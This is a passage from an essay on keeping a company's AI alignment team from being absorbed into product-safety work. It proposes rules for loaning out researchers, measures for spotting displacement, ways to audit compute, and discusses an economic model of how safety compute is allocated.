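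Short loans are also more disruptive than they look. Twelve two-week loans of five people provide the same 120 person-weeks of help, but if people need two weeks to restart their own work after each loan, the team loses 240 person-weeks, a quarter of its year. This overstates the difference, since people probably recover faster from a short absence.

### A loan rule

For this team of 20, a rule might read as follows.

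1. No more than two researchers may be on loan at once, and loans may take no more than 48 person-weeks a year.
2. Every loan has a written end date, at most six weeks after it starts. The researcher returns on that date even if the release has slipped.
3. If a researcher stays with the borrowing group, that group gives the team a funded post at once, and lends it someone suitable until the team fills the post.
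4. In an emergency, the head of safety may take up to half the team for two weeks without asking. An emergency means that a model is doing serious harm or is about to, and that nobody else available can do the work. A launch date does not count. Only the chief executive may extend the two weeks, in writing, and the borrowing group repays the time within six months.

Outside emergencies, the team would lose at most 48 person-weeks to six-week loans and 16 more to restarting its own work, or 6.7% of its year. The releases in the example need five people at a time, so the company would have to find the other three elsewhere. Between releases, those three could do the preventive work that companies skip in Repenning's firefighting model. The rule therefore requires about three extra product-safety staff, and a company unwilling to hire them should probably admit that it plans to use its alignment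 team as a reserve for product-safety work.

A researcher lent out until a fixed end date may leave a job half done. Exit criteria like those in Anthropic's April transfers avoid this and suit a one-off repair. They suit a release less well, because the next release brings new work before the old work is finished. The replacement duty can't and shouldn't stop anyone from changing jobs, but it makes the borrowing group pay for the post if it poaches a researcher.

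The emergency clause is the easiest part to abuse. The team should publish each use internally, and if the clause is used more than twice in a year, the board's committee should ask whether product safety has enough people.

### Signs of displacement

A team can be losing its purpose while everyone on it is busy and fairly content. The figures below take little time to collect. If each of the 20 researchers spent 15 minutes a week recording their time, that would take about six person-weeks a year.

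| Sign | Formula | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time on scoped work | Weeks spent within the written scope ÷ weeks available | Managers can relabel release work as research |
| Compute granted | Processor-hours granted ÷ processor-hours requested | Researchers stop asking, or ask for double |
| Waiting time | Median days from a request to the start of the job | Quick small jobs can hide a long wait for large ones |
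| Overdue loans | People past their original end date ÷ people on loan | Managers can call the move permanent |
| Projects dropped | Projects stopped within eight weeks of a release ÷ projects active at the release | Stopping a failed project is good practice |
| Departures | People who left in a year ÷ average team size | One person is five percentage points in a team of 20 |

With the loans and restarts above, the share of time on scoped work would be 800/960, or 83%. But that share could stay near 100% even as the team drifts toward fixing the current model's faults, because nearly all of that work can be called alignment, so someone has to read what the projects are. Dean and Larsen want companies to describe about 30 randomly chosen projects in each disclosure, with projects that use more compute more likely to be chosen. A team of 20 probably has fewer than 30 projects, so a reviewer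 from outside its management chain could read about all of them.

Compute requests should be counted by processor-hours. If researchers submit ten requests for 100 hours each and one for 9,000, and management grants only the ten small ones, it has granted 91% of the requests but 10% of the hours. The refused experiment was probably the one that needed a large lab. Waiting times should include requests that are still unanswered, or they will leave out the worst delays. The approval rate can also be high when researchers are too discouraged to ask for what they need. A list of experiments they wanted to run but never requested would reveal some of these cases, though people may pad that list too. A team with reserved compute has fewer requests to count and should track how much of its reserve other groups are using.

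Releases are now so frequent that their effects are hard to separate from ordinary change. With four releases a year, the eight-week periods after them cover 32 weeks and leave 20 for comparison. In a team with a dozen active projects, one more or one fewer stopped project changes the share stopped by about eight percentage points. One bad quarter therefore means little, but if researchers repeatedly stop projects soon after their colleagues go on loan, the team's leader should ask them why.

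Departures get the most attention from journalists, but they are a late sign of displacement. The Superalignment team had been short of compute for months before its leaders resigned. The reasons given for leaving are also hard to interpret, because the researcher and the company may contradict each other and neither may be free to tell the whole story. When David Robinson left OpenAI, he wrote that resignation essays had become "something of a cliché" (quoted by thezvi). Many resignations at one company are stronger evidence than one, but they don't show whether product work displaced research or people disagreed with the company's plans. An exit interview with someone outside the team's reporting line might get closer to the reason.

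Checking a team's compute from outside may be harder than checking its staff. Dean and Larsen think that extra auditing could keep the error in a company's compute figures to about 6%, even if the company had strong reasons to cheat. If they mean 6% of all compute, that is more than the 4% that safety research shares with other work in their example, so their method might catch a large hidden training run but miss the loss of an alignment team's entire allocation. Evaluators who work inside the company could do better by looking at the team's requests and job logs. Anthropic says that its embedded evaluators will monitor measures such as compute allocation, and they could also check an alignment team's reserve.

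### Idle processors and present harm

The best argument against a ring-fence is that people are getting hurt now. Suppose a chatbot is encouraging some users to harm themselves, and three alignment researchers could help fix it this month. Their project may be useful in five years, or never. Keeping them on it because of a rule about 48 person-weeks looks like caring more about a plan than about people. Leaving processors idle that month would be even harder to defend.

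The emergency clause covers this case, and the head of safety could have the three researchers the same day. Cases below the emergency threshold are harder. If a filter wrongly refuses ordinary medical questions, for example, alignment researchers could improve it, but the rule keeps them from working on it, so some users will get worse answers for a few weeks.

The conflict is milder for compute because other groups can run jobs on the team's unused processors, provided that the software stops those jobs when the team wants the processors back. This works for a batch of tests that can resume later, but not for a monitor that has to watch agents day and night, so a company can't run its permanent safeguards on borrowed alignment compute. Some compute normally sits idle anyway. In Dean and Larsen's example, spare machines, downtime and new equipment leave 7% unused.

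The objection also assumes that compute for protecting users has to come from alignment research. In the same example, the company could double the compute for its misuse classifiers by moving four percentage points from capability research, which would keep 60% of all compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies where extra safety compute should come from. In Gan's economic model, a lab divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, while a regulator limits how much service customers may lose and how long any new capability may be delayed. Taking the compute from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models. Taking it from customers does not delay new capabilities. Which source involves the smaller overall loss depends mainly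 on how much customers stand to gain once the period of rapid development is over.

In Gan's model, moving compute from customers to safety research, most of it early, reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. Among the rules Gan tested, also cutting capability research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, and nobody knows how much a given amount of safety research reduces the danger. Gan had an AI system derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, then checked its output.

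The most relevant finding on ring-fencing is that a lab loses little by committing a constant share of its resources to safety research before it knows how productive that research will be. This weakens the case for waiting until the team can prove what it needs. The exception is safety work that also advances capabilities, where the loss from committing early can be large. Much alignment research does both, so a company should check whether the resources it reserves for alignment are actually funding product improvements.

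Researchers are harder to share than processors, which can be called back in an hour, because researchers need weeks to restart their work. A reserve can also protect a team whose ideas have stopped working, and the objection about present harm gets stronger each year that it does. A regular review would partly address this. Every two years, say, the board's committee could ask outside researchers to read the team's work, and then renew the terms, change them or close the team. The committee should judge the research by whether it could help with much more capable models. If it asks how much the team helped with the last four releases, the researchers will spend the next two years on work that helps with releases.
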